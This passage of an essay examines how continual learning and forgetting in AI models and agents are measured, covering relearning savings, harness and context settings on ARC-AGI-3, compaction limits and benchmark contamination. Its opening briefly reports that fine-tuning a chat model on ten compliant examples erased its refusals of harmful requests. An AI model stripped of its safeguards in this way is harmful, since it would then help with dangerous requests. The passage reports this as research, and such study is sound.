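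They found something similar in a released model, LLaMa-2-7B-Chat. Training it on ten examples designed to make it obey any request lowered its score on a test of refusing harmful instructions from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because ten examples might reteach a general habit like refusing, but questions about other people can't teach a model someone's birthday.

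*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that such a loss can reverse without retraining on old material. A model was trained on facts about two groups of invented people, then on new facts that resembled only one of the groups. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then declined permanently. When the new facts resembled both groups, recall of both declined slowly instead.

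The collapse happens because early training on the new facts pushes all the model's old internal patterns in the same direction, which hides the old facts but leaves the differences between the patterns mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift reverses. Smaller changes that affect individual facts continue to build up and cause the lasting loss. To check this, the researchers subtracted the common shift from a small model, which eliminated the collapse. In a model that had already trained on ordinary text, removing one direction from each change to the weights restored old facts.

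A single retest therefore can't show whether knowledge is erased or hidden, and its result may depend on when the tester gives it. The difference may not matter to a user who needs the fact today, but it should matter to a developer, because hidden knowledge may need only a few reminders, while erased knowledge has to be taught again.

### Measuring how fast it comes back

Psychologists have long measured hidden memory by how quickly people relearn what they seem to have forgotten. Someone who fails an Italian vocabulary test years after school may relearn in three lessons the words that first took ten. The seven lessons they didn't need are called savings.

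*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) measured savings in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using 576 invented facts. The model might relearn a fact quickly only because it had seen the name or the style of question before, so each fact had three possible histories. In one, the model learned the correct answer. In another, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the fact itself. In the third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. After each history, the model trained on about 3,000 unrelated new facts. Copies of it then learned the original facts, one at a time.

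The model relearned facts it had once known faster than it learned new facts made of familiar parts. Over the first 16 updates, the odds it gave to the correct answer rose by about a fifth more on average for the facts it had once known. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question can't explain the result. Zhou estimates that relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a new one.

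The effect is modest, and the forgetting was only partial. At the main test point, the odds the model gave the correct answer were still about one and a half times as high for facts it had once learned as for facts it hadn't. The faster relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start. Trying to make the model forget more ruined its ability to produce text, so the experiment can't show how much survives when a model appears to have forgotten everything.

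The timing of the tests mattered here too. With widely spaced tests, the low point seemed to come 250 steps into the new training, but when Zhou tested more often, a much deeper low point appeared at around 100 steps, followed by a partial recovery.

Inamdar, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* that retesting a system on its old tasks without practice requires perfect recall, and they propose giving it a few examples first. This gives credit for knowledge that returns quickly. The tester has to give the same examples to a system that never learned the task, because a fast learner could otherwise pass without having retained anything.

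### Does forgetting less help with new tasks?

Retention matters more if it also speeds up later learning. In robot tests by Wołczyk and colleagues, however, systems trained with penalty methods forgot little but still learned new tasks slowly.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* that a method that restricts changes to the network to protect old skills will be slow to learn a new one, but this slowness doesn't mean the old skills are useless for the new task.

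To remove the effect of the restrictions, the researchers froze a copy of the network after each task. They trained a simple classifier on top of the copy, using a few images of each class from the next task, and measured its accuracy. The original network then continued its normal training. They repeated this with several training methods on six sequences of image tasks.

Methods that forgot less usually produced networks that were better at the next task. Chen and colleagues measure this link with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For networks that started from scratch and saw five images per class, the correlation was 0.92 on CIFAR-100 divided into twenty tasks. With the same images divided into five broader tasks, the correlation was only 0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

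The results don't establish that forgetting less caused the better transfer. On the three sequences where the paper compares the methods most closely, the two methods that tended to forget least could both reuse all the data from earlier tasks. Reusing that data might have both reduced forgetting and improved how the network represents images in general.

One method also broke the pattern. Among networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it transferred best despite forgetting more of the test sequence than some other methods. Chen and colleagues found that it had kept more of its original ImageNet ability and argue that this explains the result. That is plausible, but it means the pattern depends on which old skills a tester counts.

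The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how useful the retained knowledge could be, and Wołczyk and colleagues measured how fast the system learned while protecting that knowledge. For an agent on level 4 of a game, learning speed matters more, since the agent has to use the learning method it has. The frozen-copy test is better for finding out why the agent is slow.

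Researchers have more recently questioned whether a learner should try to keep everything it has learned. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field's assumption that an ideal learner should end up close to a model trained on all its tasks together. Razvan Pascanu, who worked on the robot study, is a co-author. *Forgetting is Everywhere* finds that less forgetting doesn't always make training more efficient.

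How much an agent should remember depends on the sequence of levels. In m0r0, an agent would have done better on level 5 if it had forgotten which way the control worked on level 4. In the game with the painted tile, forgetting the water rule made level 4 impossible. The value of retention is therefore clearer when levels build on each other than when tasks are loosely related, provided the rules stay the same.

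### What each control can show

Testers have several ways to narrow down the cause of a failure, and most of them need extra runs.

| Control | What it helps to isolate | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on earlier tasks | What the system can still do | Can't tell erased knowledge from hidden knowledge |
| Relearning test | Hidden knowledge | Needs a comparison with a system that never learned the task |
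| Training from scratch on one task | Failure to learn caused by earlier experience | An extra training run for every task |
| Joint training on all tasks | Whether one system can hold all the skills at once | Needs all the data together |
| Saved checkpoints | When a skill disappeared | Storage and many more tests |
| Reminder of the rules | Whether the system can combine and use them | May reveal more than the system had forgotten |

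A short sequence needs few retests, but the number grows quickly as tasks are added. Checking every task so far after each new one takes 55 tests for ten tasks and 7,260 for 120. A tester can run fewer tests by retesting only after a failure, but will then have no record of how well the system did the old task between retests.

Training from scratch and joint training provide reference scores for detecting different problems. If a network does badly on a task after learning nine others but well when trained on it from scratch, something about its earlier training interfered. If it also does badly when trained on all ten together, it may be too small for all of them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato largely ruled out this size problem for their rotated digits by training the same network on the images in mixed order.

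These controls have to change for a language model whose weights stay fixed. Starting from scratch means wiping its notes and conversation. A checkpoint is a copy of both, plus the state of the game or files. Joint training has no exact equivalent, though giving the agent all the rules at the start comes fairly close. A written reminder is easy to provide, but someone has to know the rules and state them without hinting at how to combine them.

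### Whether a retest teaches

Retesting doesn't affect a network whose weights change only during training. Researchers could therefore show it every old image and fill in an accuracy matrix without altering the learning they were measuring.

Using relearning to measure retention in the middle of a sequence would also improve that retention. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained a network on ten tasks, adding one at a time and retraining it on the earlier ones along the way. Each time the network relearned the first task, new tasks disrupted its performance on that task less, and by the last few rounds the forgetting had almost disappeared.

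The experiment also shows that a very short test, such as one with only two tasks, can lead to the wrong conclusion. Learning the second task badly disrupted the first, and the second was slower to learn than the first had been. But neither problem continued, and from the third task onward, earlier learning made new tasks increasingly easy.

An agent that keeps notes or a running conversation can learn from any retest, even without feedback. If the agent that forgot the water rule replays level 2 and then returns to level 4, it may succeed because the replay reminded it of the rule. Testers can avoid this by copying the agent when it gets stuck, running each probe on a separate copy, and deleting the copies afterwards. Zheng et al., Zhou et al. and Chen et al. all used copies this way. Testers can't copy human players, so a study that compares people with agents needs separate groups of people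 for the probes.

### Controls for language-model agents

Recent studies of agents have begun to use such controls, mostly to test whether memory helps at all. *AgentStream* (2026) compares agents on the same kinds of tasks in isolation and in sequence. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* measures retention, forgetting and generalisation separately. It also mixes different kinds of work, which is closer to how people use agents but makes it harder to tell which task caused a drop in performance.

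*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* adds a control much like Zhou's. It compares agents given memory cards matched to their task with agents given shuffled cards and agents given no memory. The shuffled cards let a tester tell whether the content of the memory helped or whether any extra text would have done as well. For Opus and GPT-5.6-Sol, the matched cards barely improved the final result over no memory. That comparison covers only four tasks on energy systems, and it doesn't show whether the cards held no useful lessons or the agents failed to use them.

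An experiment in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* separates those two explanations by changing only how the agent retrieved lessons. The proposed lessons, the decisions about which to accept and the completed tasks stayed the same. Retrieving lessons by type of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Since the agent had the same lessons in both cases, the difference came from its access to them, not from what it had learned. Lessons that are stored but not retrieved are similar to the hidden knowledge that Zheng and colleagues found in a model's weights.

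*Continual Learning Exam* proposes a control, not yet run, that resets the harness to its initial state before every ladder and keeps the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same. For Claude Code with Opus 5, the original run with revisions took 59 hours and cost $721, so the control would probably cost about the same. The control would show how much the agent gained from one ladder to the next. To find out why the agent failed a particular level, a tester would still have to copy the agent at that point and try the probes on the copy, such as restating what the earlier assignments had established and letting it retry the level.

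## Do notes and saved context count as learning?

Resetting a harness before every ladder erases the agent's notes but doesn't change its weights. A drop in the score would therefore measure lost learning only if notes count as learning, and testers disagree about whether they do. Some count anything that makes the whole system perform better later, including its notes and any earlier reasoning the harness saves. Others count only changes in the model itself or, at most, a memory that the model manages without outside design.

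The way a model saves its work can greatly affect its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one method and 99.9% with another.

### The bookkeeper's notebook

Suppose one bookkeeper memorises a firm's house rules, while another writes them in a notebook and looks them up when needed. If both produce correct accounts by the tenth week, the firm has no reason to care where they keep the rules, because it pays for the quality of the later work. This is the best argument for judging the whole system, including its notes and saved context.

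Developers also design models to work with saved context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason privately before they act, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex both work this way. A tester who discards that reasoning is therefore testing the model under conditions its developer did not prepare it for.

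Comparisons with people raise a similar problem. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give people and machines exactly the same procedure. Its human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their plans from one click to the next.

Suppose a retired accountant who knew the firm well had written the notebook. A new bookkeeper could use it to do excellent work on the first day without having learned anything from experience. A harness can contain its designer's knowledge in the same way. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for the task. Chollet made the same point about chess programs in 2019.

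Advocates of weight updates can object to counting notes as learning even when the system wrote every note itself. Notes give a model with fixed weights new text, but it reads its thousandth note no more skillfully than its first. Some skills are also hard to put into words, as Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone illustrates. Epoch AI's board game offers some support for this, since models given its first strategy guide still played far below an expert's level. But the more detailed guide helped more, so part of the gap came from the text rather than the fixed weights.

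Some systems do change their weights while they take a test. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on material from the test, such as a puzzle's worked examples, before it answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits this technique, along with combining several models, for progress among the top three entries in the 2025 contest. The contest used ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of separate grid puzzles, and the winner scored 24.03%.

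According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2, an ordinary commercial model, had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026. The two systems faced different puzzle sets and had very different resources, so their scores aren't a fair comparison of the methods. But GPT-6.2's score suggests that a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles without updating its weights for them. Neither result shows whether a weight update lasts, because nothing from one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has to carry over to the next.

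### Forty-two screens of memory

In July 2026, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The score was still low enough to puzzle OpenAI, because its model had recently solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The company reviewed Sol's attempts and traced much of the model's confusion to the harness.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes about them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

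That limit is tight for a game with several levels. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold about 42 grids. People take about 50 actions on level 6 of vc33 alone. At that rate, a model that received one grid per action would lose the start of level 6 before finishing it, and would have lost the tutorial long before that. Later levels are supposed to test whether a player has kept the early rules, but the harness deleted the evidence for those rules, and the model kept only what it happened to repeat in its recent notes.

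OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the private reasoning and compacting old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

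OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but outsiders can check the result because the games are public and OpenAI's customers can use the same settings. It is less clear how much of the 25-point gain reflects learning across levels. Retained reasoning helps a player even on the first level, because a plan made on one move is still available on the next. To isolate what carries over between levels, a tester could keep the reasoning within each level and delete it when the next level begins. Testing each setting separately would also show how much compaction added.

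Press coverage compared the 38.3% with the 7.8%, and with the 30.2% that ARC Prize had reported for Claude Opus 5. But the 38.3% comes from the public games, while the official scores come from the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. It isn't certain which set is harder. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private ones that way. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better than the policy.

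Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can turn on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model runs with different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

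### Two scores for one model

In September, starting with GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize adopted a policy of publishing two scores, each from a different harness. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context. For Astra, it saved the model's private reasoning between turns, in a form ARC Prize couldn't read, and compacted long conversations.

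ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

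The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each harness. At equal effort, the gap was never smaller than 35.9 points. The adapter run was cheaper at every effort level, at $17,332 to $23,457 compared with $26,098 to $49,791 for the standard runs. Effort makes a large difference under the standard harness and almost none with the adapter, probably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning needs a lot of reasoning on every turn to recover it, while a model that still has it can continue with its plan.

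Oddly, Astra did better under the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. With private reasoning turned off, it may have put more of its reasoning into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Comparing the notes from the two runs could test this.

ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than other models' notes, in a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. In the game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. So the low scores don't mean that it couldn't write down a rule or a plan. It may have left out something it needed twenty moves later, as a person might if they had to write instructions for a stranger after every move.

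Many people, including the technology news site The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web later corrected this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a rise of 55 points, which better context settings can't explain. Explaining the other 37 points would require Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. If Sol had scored 40% with it, for example, most of the improvement would still come from the newer model.

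The gap between harnesses persisted in later models. Faisal gives these scores from the Foundation's results of 4 December 2026, to which the table adds the earlier OpenAI models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

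The November table on ARC Prize's results page also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. The same table lists adapter scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too. If so, the order of the top two models depends on the harness, with Fable 5.2 leading GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points under the standard harness and trailing it by about 2 with the adapter.

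The adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they can hardly rank the leading models. The standard harness still separates them, but it partly measures a narrower skill, knowing what to write down before the rest of the model's thinking is lost. That skill is useful, for example when one agent hands a job to another, but a model can lack it and still be good at working out the rules of a game.

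### Help from the designer

The Foundation's main evidence for a common harness is an experiment with Duke University, where researchers built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. The Foundation tried it with Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of the game tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, it scored 0% both ways. The Decoder concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that the custom strategies didn't transfer.

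The tr87 result is good evidence that the model could see and play at least that game. The evidence against transfer is weaker because it rests on one game, bp35, which most of the human testers also failed to beat. A harness might help with many unfamiliar games and still fail on bp35.

A more general harness, Schema, has since done well on all the public games without changing the model's weights. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and what it needs to track about them. It then writes the game's rules as a program and tests the program against everything that has happened so far. If the predictions fit, the model uses the program to plan its next moves; otherwise, it revises the program.

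Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with perfect scores on 24 games, Schema would need more than 74% on the remaining one to average 98.98% over all 25, so it must have done well on bp35.

A rerun rule raises these scores above what a single attempt would give. In the Claude version, Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it too, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score. The other version used Sol, first at its extra-high effort setting and then at maximum. A system that gets 100% on half its attempts and zero on the rest would average 50% with one attempt per game, but 75% if it could replace its failures. The official tests use a single run.

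Still, the rule can't account for most of Schema's gain. The better of two scores is never more than their sum, so a second attempt of the same quality can at most double an average. Sol scored 13.3% on these games under the official harness, and a second attempt would have raised that to about 27% at best. The bigger uncertainty is whether Schema would do as well on new games, because its designers could study the public ones while building it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats public-set scores from outside teams as self-reported.

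Games that the designers have never seen are the best check on how much of their own knowledge they have built into a harness. They can't write in the rules of a hidden game, so the system has to discover them during play. When ARC Prize verifies an outside system on ARC-AGI-3, it requires the public and semi-private scores to be within 15 points of each other. The 2026 competition used another set of hidden games, on which the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

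Even then, the designer, not the model, has decided how the system should learn. Schema's designers chose to have it write and test programs. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that leaves more to the model. The agent stores its own memories, writes reusable skills, assigns work to other agents, and revises its own instructions while it plays. In two Pokémon games, it started with no memory and no tools made for the game, and reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as an agent in a handcrafted harness. A person provided the place to store memories, skills and instructions, but the agent wrote the contents. This is close to the self-managed memory that the narrower view accepts.

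A notebook can also pass from one model to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 completed all 183 public levels with a perfect score, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. No human wrote the rules down for Gemini, and the manuals improved its play, so the agents as a group had learned the games from experience. But Gemini didn't have to discover the rules that the manuals explained, so its score mostly shows that it could follow good instructions.

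### When to shorten the history

Testers who leave out every handcrafted strategy still have to decide when the model's history gets too long. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI tried two limits for compaction. One was 250,000 tokens. The other was about 90% of the most each model can hold, usually 880,000 tokens for OpenAI's models and around 950,000 for the others. The table shows how the score changed at the lower limit:

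| Model | Change in score at 250,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points |

The game has 21 objectives, so each is worth 4.8 points. When the harness shortened the history earlier, GPT-5.5 gained almost three objectives and Fable 5 lost two and a half. A long history preserves detail, but OpenAI says a fuller context can slightly impair performance. Fable 5 seems to have made better use of the extra detail than the other models.

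Any single limit would have favored one of the models. If Epoch AI had set it at 250,000 tokens, Fable 5 would have scored 11.9 points below its best. At the higher limit, GPT-5.5 would have scored 13.3 points below its best. The choice of a common limit therefore shifts the gap between the two models by 25.2 points, or just over five objectives. The biggest learning gain Epoch AI had reported by October was about the same size.

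For a time, Epoch AI ran each model at both limits and published the better score. This is fairer to models with different needs, but picking the better of two noisy results also inflates scores a little. In September, it stopped running models at both limits to save money. It now compacts at 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series, the only one it had found to benefit significantly from the higher limit.

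Epoch AI had also hired Generality Labs, an independent auditor of benchmarks, to review the test. The auditors examined the first version in July 2026 and found the game rich and very well constructed. They thought the test "may measure continual learning", but less well than it could, because it doesn't bring out what the models can do.

The audit identified the agent's notes and the summaries produced by compaction as two ways a lesson can carry over from one playthrough to a later one. It recommended switching each off to measure how much it contributed. Epoch AI replied that a run without notes or compaction would be impractical because models compact their history several times in a single playthrough. It instead relies on its two-playthrough control, which gives the agent far fewer chances to use either.

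That control can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the summaries. To do so, a tester could copy the agent after its eighth playthrough, delete the notes from one copy and the compacted history from another, and have both play the two scored games. If only the copy without notes got worse, the lessons were stored in the notes. Both copies would still compact their history during those two games, so the experiment would avoid Epoch AI's practical objection.

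The auditors also noticed that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and compacting between natural stages of the game. Epoch AI declined because it considers organising one's own notes and coping with compaction to be part of what a long task should test. That is reasonable for the main score, but a side experiment with forced reviews could show whether the agents were unable to write good notes or simply didn't stop to do it.

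Another recommendation was to use the same compaction method for every model. Epoch AI found this compelling but kept each developer's own method, because that is what customers would normally use. It won't prompt an agent to tidy its notes, because it wants the agent to manage its memory alone, but it lets the developer's software summarise that memory. EBR-bench is best understood as a test of the product a customer would get, which is also roughly what ARC Prize's adapter score measures.

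The auditors also asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch AI had begun running sets of 18 in late July but later dropped them because they cost much more and had little effect on scores.

### What a low score leaves open

A low score under one harness shows that the model failed with that memory arrangement. This is useful to anyone planning to use the same combination, but it is weak evidence that the model can't learn. Sol's 13.3% on the public games would have looked like a limit of the model if OpenAI hadn't nearly tripled the score with the same weights and two general settings.

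Comparing a model's scores under two setups helps show why it fails. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% under the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, so it can work out the rules of these games and use them. Under the standard harness, it must mostly be failing to retain what it has worked out. If a model does badly with both, it becomes more likely that it can't work out the rules, but this isn't certain, because a third setup might suit it better, as the larger context did for Fable 5.

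High scores on public games need caution because they may partly reflect the work of the people who designed the harness, or of another model that played first. On hidden games, a harness that only stores more text can't get a model to 100% unless the model can make sense of the text.

In a test of learning, who worked out a lesson matters more than where the system stores it. If an agent discovers a rule through its own play and writes it in its notes, the agent has learned it. Rules supplied in a manual are prior knowledge, so a tester should give the control run the same manual.

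Advocates of weight updates are still right about one limitation of ARC Prize's standard harness. Its notes last for a single game, and the model starts the next one with the same weights. Even a perfect score therefore shows only that the model can learn each game, not that playing one game has made it better at the next.

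## What do the earlier levels contribute to the later score?

An agent that finishes level 5 of a game quickly may have learned something useful on levels 1 to 4. It may also have been able to do level 5 from the start, or the designers may have ordered the levels so well that almost any player would have done the same. A tester normally runs the agent through the levels once, in their normal order. The score is consistent with all three explanations, so the tester needs more runs to tell them apart.

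### Four routes to level 5

In this invented example, a tester makes four copies of one agent and brings each to level 5 by a different route:

| What the agent does first | Actions it needs on level 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a cold start) | 120 |
| Plays four levels of unrelated games | 110 |
| Plays levels 1 to 4 in shuffled order | 55 |
| Plays levels 1 to 4 in the designed order | 40 |

Playing the earlier levels in the designed order saves 80 actions compared with a cold start, and this saving is the learning gain. About 10 of those actions come from general practice, such as getting used to the controls, because playing unrelated games first saves that many too. Another 55 come from the content of levels 1 to 4, and the last 15 from their order.

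The cold-start figure shows how much the agent could already do. Another model might need 45 actions from a cold start and 40 after the designed levels. It would score the same as the agent in the table on the normal test, although the earlier levels saved it only 5 actions.

The tester should do these subtractions on action counts, not on scores, because the squaring in the RHAE formula can reverse which contribution looks larger. If the human baseline for level 5 is 40 actions, the four runs score 11%, 13%, 53% and 100%. Subtracting these scores makes the order of the levels seem to contribute 47 points and their content only 40, although content saved almost four times as many actions.

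The tester should average over several shuffled orders, because four levels can go in 24 orders and some barely differ from the designed one. If the levels compound, a shuffled run might begin with level 4, which needs rules the agent has never seen. The tester then has to move the agent on after a fixed number of actions, or it may never reach level 5. An agent that struggles also gets more practice with the game, which could make the shuffled order look better than it is. The tester can avoid this by giving every copy of the agent the same number of practice actions.

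### Which of these runs testers already do

*ARC-AGI-3* describes no run that starts a player on a late level, gives it unrelated practice first, or shuffles the levels. The Foundation's software could do at least the first of these, because its test of random play can begin at any level the designers select. They reject a level if random play solves it more than once in 10,000 tries, though tutorials may be easier. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for success on level 5, but a capable model might still solve that level without any preparation.

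The human tests include some unintended practice on unrelated games. Participants played about nine games in a session, so most attempts came from people who had already played other ARC games that day. Most of the people were therefore closer to the 110 in the example, while a model, which keeps no notes from one game to the next, is closer to the 120. The people's advantage may be small because the designers made the games differ from each other. If the games came in random order, comparing people's first games with their ninth would show how large it is.

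Other benchmarks include parts of this design. Asawa and colleagues use a memory-free control, and Wołczyk and colleagues use a fresh network in their robot tests; both are cold starts. The shuffled memory cards in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* come close to unrelated practice, because they give the agent extra text with the wrong content. Shu and colleagues' planned and naive streams differ mainly in content. Asawa and colleagues also reorder problems between runs, but this averages out the effect of order instead of measuring it. None of these benchmarks compares a designed order with a shuffled one.

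### What the model knew beforehand

A low cold-start count could mean that the model is good at working out new rules, or that it was trained on something similar. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of such training in the model's behaviour.

The Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model receives the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC's own puzzles use for those digits. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's training included a good deal of ARC material. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, because much ARC material is public. It also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score.

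A developer can gain an advantage without seeing a private puzzle. It can ask a model to write new puzzles in the same style and solve them, keep the solutions that a checking program confirms, and train the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this produces millions of practice puzzles, until most of the test puzzles resemble ones the model has practised. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally".

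Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. They report that the winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. For the larger commercial models, they could not determine whether higher scores came from better reasoning, contamination (test material in the training data) or tuning for the benchmark. They also took the sharp drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of fundamental limits in the systems' ability to combine rules. GPT-6.2 later scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so those limits weren't permanent, but the score alone can't show whether better reasoning or more practice overcame them.

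The Foundation released a program for ARC-AGI-3 that replays human solutions and scores 100% on all the public games. It finishes every late level without learning anything from the early ones. This is an extreme case of what *ARC-AGI-3* calls task-specific overfitting, in which someone builds or trains a system with knowledge of particular games. Training a system on large numbers of lookalike games is domain-specific overfitting.

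The Foundation's main defence is to score models on private games that are unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. This protects against memorised solutions, but less well against general habits that models could learn from lookalike games, such as trying every key once and then clicking on each object to see what changes.

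Such a habit is a real skill that users might value, but the model would already have it at level 1, so levels 1 to 4 should get no credit for it. Suppose lookalike training cuts the cold-start count in the example from 120 to 60, while the count after the designed levels stays at 40. The normal test would give the same score as before, but the earlier levels would save only 20 actions instead of 80.

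Pokémon is a harder case because its rules are well known. In his talk *Measuring AGI Through Games No One Has Seen Before*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt (2025) pointed out that the training data of models playing the game already contained a great deal of Pokémon material. A model that wins a late battle may have learned from earlier ones, or it may have read in training which attacks work against which opponents.

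The same doubt applies to Karten's agent, which began its two games with empty notes but may already have learned about Pokémon in training. A tester could reduce the problem by changing some of a game's rules, for instance by making fire attacks strong against water creatures. A model that relies on what it learned in training would then choose badly until it learned the new rule from play.

Kamradt also worried about what developers know, since someone familiar with a game can build useful strategies into the system that plays it. He proposed a stronger test, in which a system must beat 100 games that neither it nor its developer has seen. Beating them would be good evidence that the system can learn unfamiliar games. But without a cold start on the later levels, the result wouldn't show how much of that learning carried over from one level to the next.

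### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's context tools and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. By ARC Prize's measure, it had surpassed human efficiency.

This is strong evidence that Astra can learn these games, but it doesn't measure transfer between levels. The people who set the baseline also played the levels in order, so their action counts also reflect anything they learned on earlier levels. Suppose they needed 40 actions on level 5 and Astra needed 20. The earlier levels saved Astra 5 actions if it would have needed 25 without them, and 130 if it would have needed 150, but the comparison with people is the same in both cases.

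No earlier level can help on level 1, so any lead Astra has over people there must come from its prior ability or from learning within the level. If its lead grew on later levels, that would suggest Astra was also better at carrying rules forward, although it might instead be better at planning long solutions. An average over all levels doesn't show whether the lead grew.

The smallest number of actions a level requires may be a better baseline. The Foundation estimates this "optimal playthrough" for a player who already understands the rules and the goal, and attributes the gap between it and the best human first attempt to exploration. If an agent finishes level 6 in close to the minimum, it has used almost no actions to explore, so it must have known the rules on arrival or guessed them from the screen. In a private game with unfamiliar mechanics, it would most likely have learned them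 from the earlier levels. Astra's low action counts make this plausible, but people waste moves, so using half as many actions as they did doesn't prove that Astra was near the minimum.

Astra also wrote compact symbolic models of the games. One of its notes on level 8 of s5i5 records the length of each mechanism. Another pairs operations with the positions of the controls that perform them, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In wa30, it tracked the turn number, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. Some of this information can help on the next level, such as that a certain control rotates a mechanism, but the rest describes the current board and is useless once the board changes.

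The notes show that Astra had a good model of the game by level 8, but they don't show when it worked out each part. They also come from the standard harness, in which Astra chooses what notes to carry forward, whereas the 96% figure comes from the developer's own tools.

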